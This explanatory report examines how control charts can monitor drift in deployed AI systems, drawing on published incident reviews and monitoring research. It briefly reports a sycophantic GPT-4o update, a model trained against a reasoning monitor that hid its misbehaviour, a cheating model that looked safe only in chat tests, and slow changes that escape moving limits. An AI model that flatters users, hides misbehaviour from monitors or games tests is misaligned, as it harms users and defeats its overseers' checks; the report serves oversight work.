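The study covers two small models, and Kaplan caused the drift deliberately rather than studying a provider's updates. It is not known whether reasoning also hides drift in larger models.

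### AI judges as measuring instruments

People cannot read 100,000 conversations a day, so operators often use an AI judge, a model that grades another model's output against written criteria. Kaplan argues that a judge need not be more capable than the model it grades. If the judge makes the same errors before and after a change, the errors cancel in the comparison.

This is only partly right. Let f be the true failure rate, s the share of failures that the judge catches and w the share of good answers that it wrongly fails. The measured rate is

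m = s × f + w × (1 − f),

so if f rises by an amount D, m rises by (s − w) × D. A constant bias does cancel, but missed failures make every change look smaller. When Kaplan's classifier graded medical answers of known quality, it passed all the correct ones but caught only 77 percent of the harmful ones. A true rise of 10 points would therefore appear as 7.7.

Some judges are much worse. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation of advice on treating children. Judges asked for a simple pass or fail passed 89 to 100 percent of the answers that doctors had rated unsafe. A chart of such verdicts would hardly move if unsafe answers doubled. The usual check, the percentage of cases on which judge and doctors agree, can hide this failure. If doctors rate 5 answers in 100 unsafe and the judge passes all 100, the judge and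 doctors still agree on 95 percent of them.

A judge can also change. Abou Mrad and colleagues also describe an audit of three commercial systems that write doctors' notes, in which changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors the judge confirmed from 9.3 to 79.0 percent. Updating the model behind the judge can affect its verdicts too, even if the product keeps its name.

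Smaller changes to a judge are enough to cause false signals. Suppose a judge catches 80 percent of failures and wrongly fails 1 percent of good answers. With a true failure rate of 5 percent, the measured rate is 4.95 percent. If an update makes the judge wrongly fail 3 percent of good answers, the measured rate rises to 6.85 percent. The live-traffic chart, which has an upper limit of 6.5 percent, would then signal on most days, and the operator would look for a fault in a model that had not changed.

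A judge can be checked against known cases, much as a baker checks a scale with a reference weight. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend having the judge re-score a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already labelled. If those scores move, the judge has changed. If they stay the same while the scores of new answers move, the cause is more likely the model or its users. The reference cases need to include enough failures of the kinds that matter, and people have to label them. In Kaplan's check of the classifier's labels, an AI assistant labelled all 60 replies, but a person labelled only 20 of them.

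An operator who switches to a new judge can have it score all the old replies, if they were kept, and recalculate the limits the same day. A baker who buys a better scale has to wait for a new baseline because the old loaves are gone.

A fixed judge can still become a poor instrument if a team uses its scores to choose which version of a system goes live. Abou Mrad and colleagues give the example of an AI system that omits from a doctor's note the instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If the judge doesn't check for such instructions, the note passes. A team that keeps trying new prompts and choosing the highest-scoring one may then select a version that omits these instructions more often, and the chart will show an improvement. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend comparing the new version with the old one on cases that weren't used in the selection, using assessors who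 don't know the judge's scores.

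## Does the behaviour of deployed AI meet the assumptions?

A language model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, stay the same until someone trains it again. The process being charted can still change, because users deal with a larger system. The company that runs it adds standing instructions to each conversation (the system prompt), connects the model to tools and stored documents, and spreads the work over many computers. All of these can change while the weights stay fixed, and so can the users.

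### Fixed weights in a changing system

In spring 2026, programmers complained that Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's tool for writing software, had got worse. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company had made three changes to the tool between 4 March and 16 April. None of them affected the API, which lets other companies' software use the same models directly. Someone charting Claude Code might therefore have seen three effects that would not have appeared in a chart of a model used through the API.

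The software that runs a model can also alter its answers. In August 2025 Anthropic rewrote the code that selects the likelier next words, from which one is drawn at random. This exposed a fault in a fast method of ranking words by probability, which sometimes discarded the most probable one. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains that the fault depended on unrelated factors, such as which operations had run just before, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

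Customers can often pin a model, which means requesting a specific version instead of whichever one the name currently refers to. This removes the largest source of change, but Żatuchin warns that a provider can still alter the numerical precision, the safety filters or the way it distributes requests among servers without announcing a new version.

### How long does the behaviour stay the same?

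Evidence that a model can change while keeping its name dates back to 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then used in ChatGPT. They reported large changes on several tasks. Kaplan, who summarises their work, notes that they also measured how often a version gave a different answer when asked the same question again. The rates were 2.8 and 7.0 percent, so a difference of a few percent between March and June could have been noise.

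Those versions are long out of date, but a more recent study found the same problem. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through a single API name that the provider can point at newer versions. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test. Two measurements can't show whether the change was sudden or gradual, and Kaplan notes that neither study gives the smallest change it could have detected. Weekly tests would have helped to date the change, but two months of them would have given only about nine points, and a baseline needs about 25.

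Frequent updates make baselines hard to collect. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI made five major updates to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT within about a year of its launch in May 2024, or about one every ten weeks. Collecting a baseline for a daily chart would take more than a third of each interval, and the next update would make the control limits obsolete.

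A product's behaviour is therefore stationary only for stretches of time, if at all. These stretches can be much longer for a pinned model, but the customer must either trust the provider's word that the serving software has not changed or test for changes.

### An update that users liked

The companies' accounts of their failures show how much a control chart could have added. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

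Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests showed no problem, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some of the staff who try out each model by hand had said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test and trial results and launched it. None of its launch tests measured sycophancy, although its researchers had been discussing the risk for some time.

OpenAI monitored early use and user feedback over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and on Monday the company began to restore the old version.

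Charts of the existing measurements would not have helped, because those measurements made the update look like an improvement. Users' ratings were an especially poor guide, since people often like being agreed with. OpenAI had also used those ratings to train the update, which it thinks probably made the problem worse. A probe set for sycophancy might well have revealed the change, but this would not have required a chart. OpenAI knew exactly when the model would change, so it could have run the probes on the old and new versions before launch and compared their answers.

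### Three faults in the servers

Anthropic had a harder problem in August and September 2025, when three unrelated faults overlapped. One was the ranking fault. Another inserted Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious errors into code. The third sent some short requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long texts, and the answers got worse.

This routing fault began on 5 August and affected about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine load-balancing change made it much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 percent. Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September, but the fix took another two weeks to reach every platform.

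Before releasing a change, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety tests, had engineers try it, and deployed it to a small group. These checks missed the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. At first, Anthropic could not distinguish these reports from normal variation in feedback. It later concluded that it had relied too much on noisy tests. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its status page, credits detailed user reports with helping to isolate the faults.

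Whether a chart would have been quicker depends on what it plotted. Anthropic did not publish how much worse the misrouted answers were, so this calculation assumes they failed 20 percentage points more often than usual. With 0.8 percent of requests misrouted, the overall failure rate would rise by only 0.16 points. That is about a third of a sigma on the live-traffic chart in the earlier example, where sigma was half a point. A CUSUM with the usual settings would take about 90 days to detect the rise, but this phase lasted 24 days.

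In the later phase, if 8 percent of a day's requests were misrouted, the failure rate would rise by 1.6 points, or 3.2 sigma, and even a Shewhart chart would probably signal that day. Anthropic was already investigating by then. But when complaints jumped on 29 August, its engineers did not immediately connect them with the load-balancing change, and a chart showing when the failure rate rose might have helped them find the cause sooner.

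The overall failure rate was the wrong thing to plot because it mixes healthy servers with faulty ones, just as a sample with one bottle from each of four machines hides the differences between the machines. A count of short requests arriving at the long-text servers would have revealed the routing fault in its first phase, without anyone having to judge the answers.

The stray characters were also easy to count. Suppose one reply in 10,000 normally contains characters from an unexpected script, and the fault raises this to one in 1,000. With 100,000 replies a day, the daily count rises from 10 to 100, well above the upper control limit of about 19. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

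Someone would have had to think of these counts beforehand, and they are easier to think of in hindsight. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the software developer Mike Hearn, who was struck by an apparent lack of unit tests. These check that a small piece of code gives the right result for a known input. His objection is fair for the ranking fault, because ranking has a right answer and testing it directly makes more sense than waiting for the prose to get worse.

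### Complaints with no single cause

A month later, OpenAI also received complaints, about its coding tool Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the Codex team took them seriously even though neither its own experience of the tool nor its main product figures showed a problem.

The team found no large fault that could explain a steady decline, but it did find several small ones. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and the team removed it. A fault in how the software constrained the model's choice of words made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions. A daily count of unexpected scripts would have been useful here too, making this the second company it would have helped within about two months.

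Other causes lay partly in how people used the tool. When a conversation grows too long for the model, Codex replaces it with a summary and continues. Tests confirmed that results got worse with each summary in a session, and a growing share of sessions contained summaries. Users were also connecting more outside tools. The average result could get worse as people gave Codex longer and more complicated work, even if the model and program stayed the same.

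Engineers invented the CUSUM for drift like this, and a chart could plausibly have caught it. The best candidate to chart is the share of sessions with at least one summary. A chart of success rates would have moved more slowly, and the team would still have had to work out why it moved.

### Three changes to one coding tool

The changes to Claude Code in 2026 failed in different ways. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the tool's default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks before it acts, from high to medium. Its tests had shown a slight loss of quality and a large gain in speed, and a message in the tool explained the change. Users disliked it, and Anthropic reversed it on 7 April. The special cause was known from the first day. A control chart might have shown that quality fell more in real use than in the tests, but Anthropic's mistake was to think users would accept the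 loss.

On 26 March Anthropic released a change that was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it kept clearing the reasoning at every later step. The model kept working but had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it repeated itself and seemed forgetful. Code reviews, automated tests and the staff's own use of the tool did not catch the bug, and two unrelated internal experiments made it even harder to reproduce. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

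A probe set of single questions would not have triggered this bug, because no question would have followed an hour's pause. But Anthropic believes the bug also made the system reprocess text that it would normally have kept in a cache (a temporary store), which may be why some customers used up their allowance faster than expected. Cache use is simple to record, and a chart of it for resumed sessions would plausibly have shown the problem within days.

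The last change, on 16 April, was an instruction to keep final replies to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more, and text between steps to 25 words or fewer. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One of them showed a 3 percent drop, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April. With enough tests, one will show a drop by chance, but this one did so for both models Anthropic tried, so the effect is probably real. Running the broader tests before the release would have been more useful than any control chart.

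In most of these cases, users noticed the trouble before the company's measurements showed it. That may make the measurements look worse than they are, because companies rarely publish long explanations of faults they caught before anyone complained.

### What public trackers can detect

Outsiders have tried to settle such complaints by testing a product every day. One tracker, run by MarginLab, gives Claude Code programming tasks from the SWE-Bench-Pro benchmark. In early 2026 it showed a statistically significant drop of about 4 percent over a month, which set off a long discussion among programmers, reproduced on frontpage.

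A co-author of the SWE-bench benchmark objected there that the tracker ran only 50 tasks, once a day. Another participant called its daily threshold, 14 percentage points either way, meaningless. The threshold looks like an ordinary 95 percent margin. If the tool solves about half the tasks, the standard deviation of a day's score is at most

√(0.5 × 0.5/50) = 7.1 points,

and 1.96 times this is 13.9. A threshold of that kind can give a false alarm about once in 20 days. Three-sigma limits would be 21 points from the average.

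A drop of 4 points is a little over half a sigma on this scale. A Shewhart chart would take about 130 days to detect it and a CUSUM about 30. Anthropic's 100-word instruction lasted four days, so the tracker had almost no chance of detecting an effect of that size.

The benchmark's co-author recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. That would reduce sigma to 1.3 points or less, and a Shewhart chart would then usually detect a 4-point drop within two days, but it would cost 30 to 60 times as much. Repetition also doesn't remove noise that affects a whole day's runs, such as noise caused by an overloaded server, which the co-author mentioned as a source of variation.

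If the 50 tasks are the same every day, the true sigma is lower than 7.1 points, as it was for the probe set, so the tracker may be more sensitive than this calculation suggests. Repeated baseline runs would show how much more sensitive it is. The tracker also has the advantage of testing the actual product, including the system prompt and tools. But if it runs every task without a break, it too would miss a bug that appears only after an hour's pause.

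Users' impressions are a doubtful guide to whether a model has drifted. One developer, who runs a consumer product based on a language model, wrote that heavy users always say the model is getting worse. Many times, the developer had announced an improvement before it went live, and users immediately praised the return of the quality they had missed. This is only an anecdote, but it helps explain why Anthropic found early complaints hard to interpret.

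### Are the measurements independent?

Messages in a live conversation are not independent, because each reply depends on what came before. Xie adds that users adapt to earlier answers and that tools feed a model's actions back to it, so Xie prefers to treat a whole interaction as the unit rather than a single question and answer.

Users' reactions alone can change the measured failure rate. Suppose a model fails 5 questions in 100 on the first attempt, users repeat a failed question until it works, and half of the repeats fail. The 5 questions then produce, on average, 10 failures among 110 messages, a rate of 9 percent. If users later give up after the first failure, the measured rate falls to 5 percent even though the model has not improved.

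Faults also cluster. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so a conversation sent to the wrong server tended to return there. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code during the fault had at least one message misrouted, and some had many.

The standard correction for clusters is simple. If conversations have m messages each, and the correlation between messages in the same conversation is r, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

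1 + (m − 1)r.

With 10 messages and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so 100,000 messages contain about as much information as 27,000 independent ones. This matters less for a live product, because nearly all of the half-point sigma in the earlier example came from differences between days, and limits based on day-to-day variation already include the effect of clustering.

The behaviour of deployed AI does not meet the assumptions behind control limits based on a formula. Kaplan cites Messing (2026), who found that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60 percent too small. An operator who set three-sigma limits from these standard errors would see between 7 and 23 percent of points fall outside the limits even when nothing was wrong.

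Memory can make a model's behaviour on one day depend on earlier days. Some agents (models that work through a task in many steps) keep notes for later sessions. If a firm's bookkeeping agent records a wrong rule on Monday, it may repeat the error until somebody corrects the note. The daily error counts are then autocorrelated, which makes control limits calculated from moving ranges too narrow. In a service with a million separate users, one bad note hardly affects the total. OpenAI found that stored memories of a user sometimes worsened sycophancy, but had no evidence that they generally did. Agents that keep learning are harder to monitor because their baseline also changes.

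A probe set avoids most of this if the operator starts a new session for every question and turns memory off. But answers to different wordings of the same question tend to go wrong together, which is why Kaplan treated six wordings as one unit. With sticky routing, separate questions from one account might also all reach the same faulty server.

### Do the numbers follow a bell curve?

The assumption that the data follow a bell curve causes the least trouble. A daily failure rate averages over thousands of answers, so it usually follows a bell curve closely enough. Rare failures can go on the charts described earlier, which plot the gaps between failures.

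The amount of variation is more of a problem than its shape. Żatuchin's figures on brand recommendations support what the earlier examples showed about p-charts. If a model named brands independently and at a constant average rate, the variance of the number per answer would equal its mean. When the same question was repeated, the variance averaged 0.17 to 0.31 times the mean, depending on the model. Across 250 different questions, it was 1.40 to 1.54 times the mean. Counting from a fixed list of 50 brands may have lowered these figures somewhat, but a formula that assumes a ratio of 1 would still overestimate the variance for a repeated question and underestimate it across different questions.

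### Does the number keep its meaning?

Unlike a loaf's weight in grams, a score for an AI system's behaviour may not mean the same in March as it did in January, particularly if the developer uses that score in training.

Kaplan cites an experiment in which Baker and colleagues (2025) penalised a model during training whenever a second model, reading its reasoning, detected misbehaviour. The model learned to keep misbehaving while writing reasoning that looked innocent.

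Suppose a model takes forbidden shortcuts in 20 of 100 tasks and mentions 15 of them in its reasoning. If it still takes 20 but mentions only 5, the count of mentioned shortcuts falls by two thirds although the model behaves no better. Baker and colleagues saw this effect during training, not as drift in a deployed product. But the next version of a product will also have been through training, so its scores may not be comparable with the old version's. Where possible, the operator should chart the shortcuts themselves, for example by checking whether the finished program really does the task.

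Tests can lose their meaning in the same way. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) used chat-style prompts to give further safety training to a model that had learned to cheat. The model then looked well behaved in chat-style tests, but not when it worked as an agent. An operator who charted only the chat tests would have concluded that the problem was solved. Models can also often tell when they are being tested and may behave differently then, although Kaplan found no sign that this had affected the drift results.

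Sometimes the meaning of a measurement changes without any training. Codex users complained that tasks were taking longer, while OpenAI's figures showed that latency, the delay in responding, had improved. In a few of the reported sessions, the model was retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits, so a job could be slow even if each response was quick. Similarly, a programmer who gives a model "the same task" every month is giving it a harder one if the program has grown.

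### Where the charts fit best

A pinned model tested on a fixed probe set comes much closer to meeting Shewhart's assumptions. The questions don't change, using new sessions keeps the answers nearly independent, and the operator can collect a baseline in days by running the set several times a day.

Updates are manageable if the operator knows about them, because a known update is a special cause whose source and date are already identified. Suppose the operator runs the 1,000-question probe set from the earlier example four times before an update and four times after it. The standard error of the difference in mean failures per run is about 1.6, so the comparison has an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise of 4.4 failures per run, which is less than half a percentage point. The comparison could take an afternoon. The operator then computes new limits for the new version and uses the chart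 to detect unannounced changes.

Labels are useful only if people can sort through them. Anthropic said it had listed two changes to Claude Code in its public changelog (Fortune, 2026), yet complaints continued for weeks before the company published a full explanation. During the Codex investigation, OpenAI removed more than 60 feature flags (switches that turn parts of the software on or off) and planned to remove 80 more. With that many switches, a signal on a given day may have several labelled causes or none.

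When a control chart shows a change in an AI system, the operator can look for the cause by experiment, as long as they have kept the old versions and the provider still runs the old model. This is an advantage over a bakery, which can't bake last month's loaves again. OpenAI reran its tests on every version of the Codex program from 0.40 onwards and on two months of changes to its prompts, and ruled out several possible causes. Anthropic could remove one line of a prompt and measure the effect.

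The table gives a verdict on each assumption for a pinned model on a fixed probe set and for a live product.

| Assumption | Pinned model, fixed probe set | Live product |
|---|---|---|
| The process stays the same between known changes | Mostly, if the serving software stays the same | No, because users and their tasks keep changing |
| The baseline comes from one process | Yes, with constant settings and servers | Only if separated by version, server and type of use |
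| Measurements are independent | Nearly, with a new session for each question | Not within conversations, and only roughly between days |
| The numbers follow a bell curve | Close enough for totals | Close enough, except for rare failures |
| The number keeps its meaning | Usually, until a new version has trained on similar tests | Often not |

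## Can the limits follow a changing system without hiding drift?

The operator of a live AI product can fix its control limits once or keep recomputing them as the product changes. A chart with fixed limits signals after every lasting change, including ones the operator wanted. If a company connects its support chatbot to order records and the answers get longer, a chart of answer length will signal every day from then on, and a real fault will be hard to notice among those signals.

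The alternative is a moving window, in which the operator recomputes the average and the limits each day from, say, the latest 200 days. The average and limits gradually adjust to the longer answers, but they would also adjust to a fault.

*Your control chart might be hiding a process shift right now* (Dudley and Michelson, 2026) compares recalculating control limits with each new point to a thermostat that updates its comfortable temperature at every reading, so the room can get a degree hotter each day without the cooling ever starting. In one of the paper's examples, a process becomes more variable after the 24th sample. Limits recalculated from all the data so far widen with each new point and give no signal, while limits fixed after the 24th sample show the change clearly.

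Fixed limits need a lot of baseline data to work well, because any error in the first estimate stays in the chart (Zago and Capizzi, 2023, *Cautious learning*). Recomputing the limits from newer data reduces that error but may let in data from a process that has already changed. Capizzi and Masarotto (2020), in *Guaranteed in-control control chart performance with cautious parameter learning*, therefore propose delaying the updates. They found that this made false alarm rates more consistent and detected changes better than the usual remedy of widening the limits.

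### Slow drift in a moving window

Suppose the bakery's loaves get 0.05 grams lighter each day, which is 0.01 sigma, and the baker recomputes the limits daily from the last 200 loaves. Those loaves are about 100 days old on average, so today's loaf is only about 5 grams lighter than their average. For a window of w periods and a drift of d sigma per period, the difference is

d(w + 1)/2 = 0.01 × 201/2 = 1.005 sigma.

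The drift also spreads out the weights inside the window. It adds d²(w² − 1)/12 to their variance, so their standard deviation becomes

√(1 + 0.01² × (200² − 1)/12) = 1.155 sigma.

If the baker uses this standard deviation, the limits are 3.46 sigma from the window's average. The newest loaf is already expected to be one sigma towards the lower limit, so it crosses that limit if random variation takes it another 2.46 sigma down, which happens about 0.7 percent of the time. The baker gets about seven signals in 1,000 days, compared with the usual three. After those 1,000 days the loaves have lost ten sigma, or 50 grams, and a customer who accepts anything above 780 grams would reject practically all of them. With fixed limits, about half of charts would have signalled within roughly 90 days, when the loaves were less than 5 grams light.

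All seven signals would be on the light side, which is a clue, but the baker would have to look back over nearly three years of charts to see it.

The table shows how the result depends on the way the baker sets the limits. In the rows with a gap, the window leaves out the latest 100 days.

| Limits | Newest loaf's average distance from the centre line | Distance of the limits | Loaves that signal |
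|---|---|---|---|
| Moving, sigma from the whole window | 1.0 sigma | 3.5 sigma | 0.7% |
| Moving, sigma from moving ranges | 1.0 sigma | 3.0 sigma | 2.3% |
| Moving with a gap, sigma from the whole window | 2.0 sigma | 3.5 sigma | 7% |
| Moving with a gap, sigma from moving ranges | 2.0 sigma | 3.0 sigma | 16% |
| Fixed, after 1,000 days | 10 sigma | 3.0 sigma | Practically all |

Estimating sigma from the whole window works even less well when the drift is fast. At 0.1 sigma a day, the newest loaf is ten sigma from the window's average, but the drift has widened the limits to 17.6 sigma. The chart would probably signal in the first weeks, then stop once the window held only loaves baked during the drift. If the baker used moving ranges to estimate sigma, nearly every loaf would signal.

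Disease surveillance already uses gaps between the baseline and the day being tested. One algorithm in *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* uses a seven-day baseline and a two-day gap. *Syndromic Surveillance Using Veterinary Laboratory Data* uses a 50-day baseline and a ten-day gap, and removes suspected outbreaks from the data before they enter the baseline. Gaps this short suit an outbreak that grows within days, but not a drift that lasts for years. A longer gap makes slow drift easier to see, but it also makes a harmless change cause signals for longer.

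### Simulated agents that learn

Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, studied the same choice in a simulated group of five AI agents built on gpt-4o-mini. The simulation used 50 questions, 40 with permanent answers and 10 with answers that changed from time to time, like the answer to "What is the weather today?" Each agent began with a different share of the answers and could learn the rest only by asking the others.

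Agents that kept their first answers soon got only about 20 percent of the changing questions right, no better than guessing. Agents that gave more weight to recent information did much better, so a healthy system had to keep changing.

At each step, Helm and colleagues embedded the agents' answers, reduced the embeddings to one number for the whole group, and charted it. When they computed the limits once, from steps 100 to 300, the number drifted below the centre line and set off repeated false alarms. It stayed mostly inside the limits when they kept recomputing them from the last 200 steps.

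Helm and colleagues conclude that systems like this need moving limits. But the number they charted changes whenever the answers change, whether the answers are right or wrong. The agents reached near-perfect accuracy on the 40 permanent questions, so a chart of that accuracy could probably have kept fixed limits. They also computed the number from the whole record, including later steps. To chart it live, an operator would have to define the number from a reference period, so even a chart with moving limits would depend on that fixed period.

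The most useful result is a lemma about lasting shifts. If the process average rises and stays at the new level, new points look high while the window still holds older data. Once 200 new points have filled the window, the rise is in every point and in the window's average, so it cancels out. The chance of a signal then returns to the ordinary false alarm rate.

If the limits are recalculated from a moving window, a shift may never be noticed. With a 200-period window and sigma calculated from the whole window, a one-sigma shift has only about a 60 percent chance of causing any signal before the window fills with data from after the shift. Over the same stretch, an unchanged process has about a 40 percent chance of a false alarm, while fixed limits would detect the shift 99 percent of the time.

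A CUSUM has the same weakness if its target moves with the window, because it keeps only the total it built up while the shift was entering the window. The proof assumes independent measurements from a constant distribution, and Helm and colleagues admit that their simulation violates this assumption. But the cancellation doesn't depend on independence, so the lemma probably holds more widely.

Helm and colleagues also show, in simulations and in a proof that rests on further assumptions, that a deliberate change can go undetected by moving limits if it is slow enough. They conjecture, but have not proved, that no monitor can both tolerate all legitimate change and detect every adversary. This is plausible for a monitor that uses only the charted numbers, because legitimate and harmful changes can move those numbers identically. People can sometimes tell the two apart using other information,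 such as a record of what the company changed, and the remedies below depend on such information.

### Keeping the original reference in view

One remedy is to use both moving and fixed limits. The moving limits show sudden changes, and a comparison with the original baseline shows how much the process has changed in total.

The comparison need not be daily. Suppose the baker keeps the moving chart but every 50 days compares the average of the latest 50 loaves with that of the original 200. The standard error of the difference is

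√(1/50 + 1/200) = 0.16 sigma.

With a drift of 0.01 sigma a day, the latest 50 loaves differ from the original average by about 0.26 sigma at the first review and 0.76 at the second. The second difference is nearly five standard errors, so a three-standard-error limit would detect it about 96 percent of the time. False alarms would occur about once in 370 reviews, or roughly once every 50 years.

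The drawback is that legitimate changes also produce signals. If the baker deliberately switches to a lighter recipe, every later review will produce a signal, and somebody must judge each time whether the recipe explains the whole difference. An AI operator faces the same judgement with every intended update.

### When may somebody reset the limits?

Another remedy is to leave the limits alone until a known change makes them obsolete. Wheeler, in *When Do I Recalculate My Limits?*, passes on four questions from Perry Regier of Dow Chemical:

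- Do the data behave in a distinctly different way than before?
- Does anyone know why?
- Is the new behaviour desirable?
- Do people intend and expect it to continue?

People should set new limits only if the answer to all four questions is yes. If the data have changed but any other answer is no, they should look for the cause of the change or remove it.

NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Making data count* (2019) has a flow chart in which staff ask whether a change is statistically significant, whether they can identify a real change in the process behind it, and whether it has lasted long enough. Unlike Regier's list, the flow chart doesn't ask whether the change is desirable, so a hospital could follow it and accept a known deterioration as normal. But desirability can be hard to judge. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, it would have answered yes to all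 four of Regier's questions, but many users would have called the change undesirable.

The guide uses dice to show the risks of recomputing limits too early or not at all. It reports 15 rolls of an ordinary die, then 12 more with 20 added to each result to imitate a new treatment that worked. Limits recomputed from the first four improved results were so narrow that three of the later rolls gave false signals. The guide then imitates a decline with results between 14 and 16. These results still looked like an improvement against the original limits, so an analyst who never reset the limits would have missed the decline.

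The English health service's advisers give no formula for when to recalculate the limits. *Application of Statistical Process Control Charts Rules, An Art or Science?* (Bahuleyan, 2025) reports that they suggest waiting for at least 8 points after a change, and ideally 15 to 20, and keeping the old limits visible beside the new ones. If people expect the average to move but not the spread, Wheeler would combine the new average with the old sigma, which makes new limits available sooner. Xie adds that guarantees about an AI system's accuracy may also have to be suspended after such a change until the operator can re-establish them.

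Even a documented reset can hide a fault. *Missed detection of significant positive and negative shifts in gentamicin assay* (Koerbin, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes an Australian hospital laboratory that measured gentamicin, an antibiotic that can damage hearing and the kidneys at high levels. In May 2016 the manufacturer recalled its test because results were 15 to 20 percent too high. In October the laboratory introduced a revised version that, on the manufacturer's advice, multiplied every result by 0.8. The factor was wrong, and patients' results were about 20 percent too low until a second recall in March 2017.

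The laboratory knew the date of the change and had checked the revised test before using it. But it adjusted the target for its control sample whenever it changed tests, and Koerbin and colleagues blame this practice for the missed error. Several control results still fell below the lower limit, but staff only monitored them, because the limits came from a different test and seemed too narrow. An outside quality programme also failed to reveal the error, because it compared the laboratory with others using the same faulty test. Doctors who later reviewed patients' records reported no harm.

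Koerbin and colleagues then charted the patients' own results against limits fixed from the first half of 2015. This chart would have revealed the first fault two months before the recall. It missed the second fault at this laboratory because patients' results varied so much that the limits were 40 percent above and below the average. A fixed reference is therefore not enough if the measurement is too noisy.

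Small errors can also add up over many resets. *Calibration* describes a Norwegian study in which measured blood sugar rose over more than seven years, both in people with diabetes and in people presumed healthy. Differences between successive batches of the test chemicals, which the manufacturer had not corrected, caused the rise.

### A cap on total movement

A cap prevents a series of acceptable changes from adding up to an unacceptable one. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated what happens without a cap. Drug regulators call the problem bio-creep. If each new product only has to be nearly as good as the last, quality can keep declining even though every product passes.

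In one simulation, a company repeatedly updated a diagnostic model. Each update made the model 2.5 percentage points worse at either recognising sick patients or clearing healthy ones, and 1.25 points better at the other, alternating between the two. The approval rule compared each update with the latest approved version and accepted it if it was better on one measure and no more than 5 points worse on the other. Twenty such updates would lower both measures by 12.5 points, and the simulated model did end up much worse on both.

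Comparing each update only with the first version limits the total decline, but it lets the company lose any improvement made since. If accuracy has risen from 80 to 90 percent, an update that takes it back to 80 may still pass. This rule had the worst results in a simulation where the updates alternately improved and declined. Feng and colleagues had more success requiring each update to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. But these stricter tests can slow the approval of good updates, and comparing updates with the latest version gave the best average performance in the same simulation.

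For a system that learns continuously, the people in charge have to choose the size of the cap and decide what happens when the system reaches it. A change of 0.01 sigma per period reaches a two-sigma cap after 200 periods, whether it comes from legitimate learning or harmful drift. If they raise the cap every time without a proper review, the cap becomes another moving baseline.

The monitor in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives an alarm only when there is strong evidence that a model's average error rate since deployment exceeds its original rate by more than a chosen tolerance. The chance of ever giving a false alarm stays below a level set in advance, such as 5 percent, however long the monitor runs. To save labour, an AI model labels most of the data, and a small set of true labels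 is used to correct the bias in its labels.

This monitor averages errors since deployment, so it is slow to detect a late change. Suppose a model fails 5 percent of the time for 1,000 days and 9 percent after that, and the tolerance is 2 points. The average doesn't reach 7 percent for another 1,000 days. An operator could avoid this delay by comparing only recent errors with the original rate, but would have fewer labels to rely on.

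### Asking whether the result is acceptable

Specification limits, such as the customer's minimum of 780 grams, don't move with the process. About 2 percent of loaves would fall below that minimum by day 200 of the drift, and half by day 400. Checking loaves against the minimum would reveal the drift much later than fixed control limits would, but it causes no alarms when a change leaves the loaves heavy enough.

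Some monitors for AI models apply the same principle. *WATCH* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. If a hospital's patients become slightly younger, the predictions should remain good, since the model was trained on many young patients and their risk is easier to predict. The monitor adapts to this change without raising an alarm, but it is designed to raise one if the relation between patients' characteristics and sepsis changes. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) covers models that keep adjusting to new data, which can make them worse over time. Its monitor tracks a model's estimated error rate and raises an alarm when the rate passes a preset threshold.

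Somebody has to decide in advance what is acceptable and express it as a number. That is fairly easy for the weight of bread or the accuracy of a diagnosis, but much harder for how often a chatbot may flatter its users. They also have to measure the right thing, which OpenAI did not do in its tests before launching the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

NHS England and NHS Improvement recommend reporting control and acceptability separately, with one icon for whether a measurement has changed and another for whether the service can be expected to meet its target. If a clinic's waiting times have got significantly longer but are still well within the target, it would get a warning on the first icon and a good mark on the second. Its staff could then look for the cause before patients start waiting too long.
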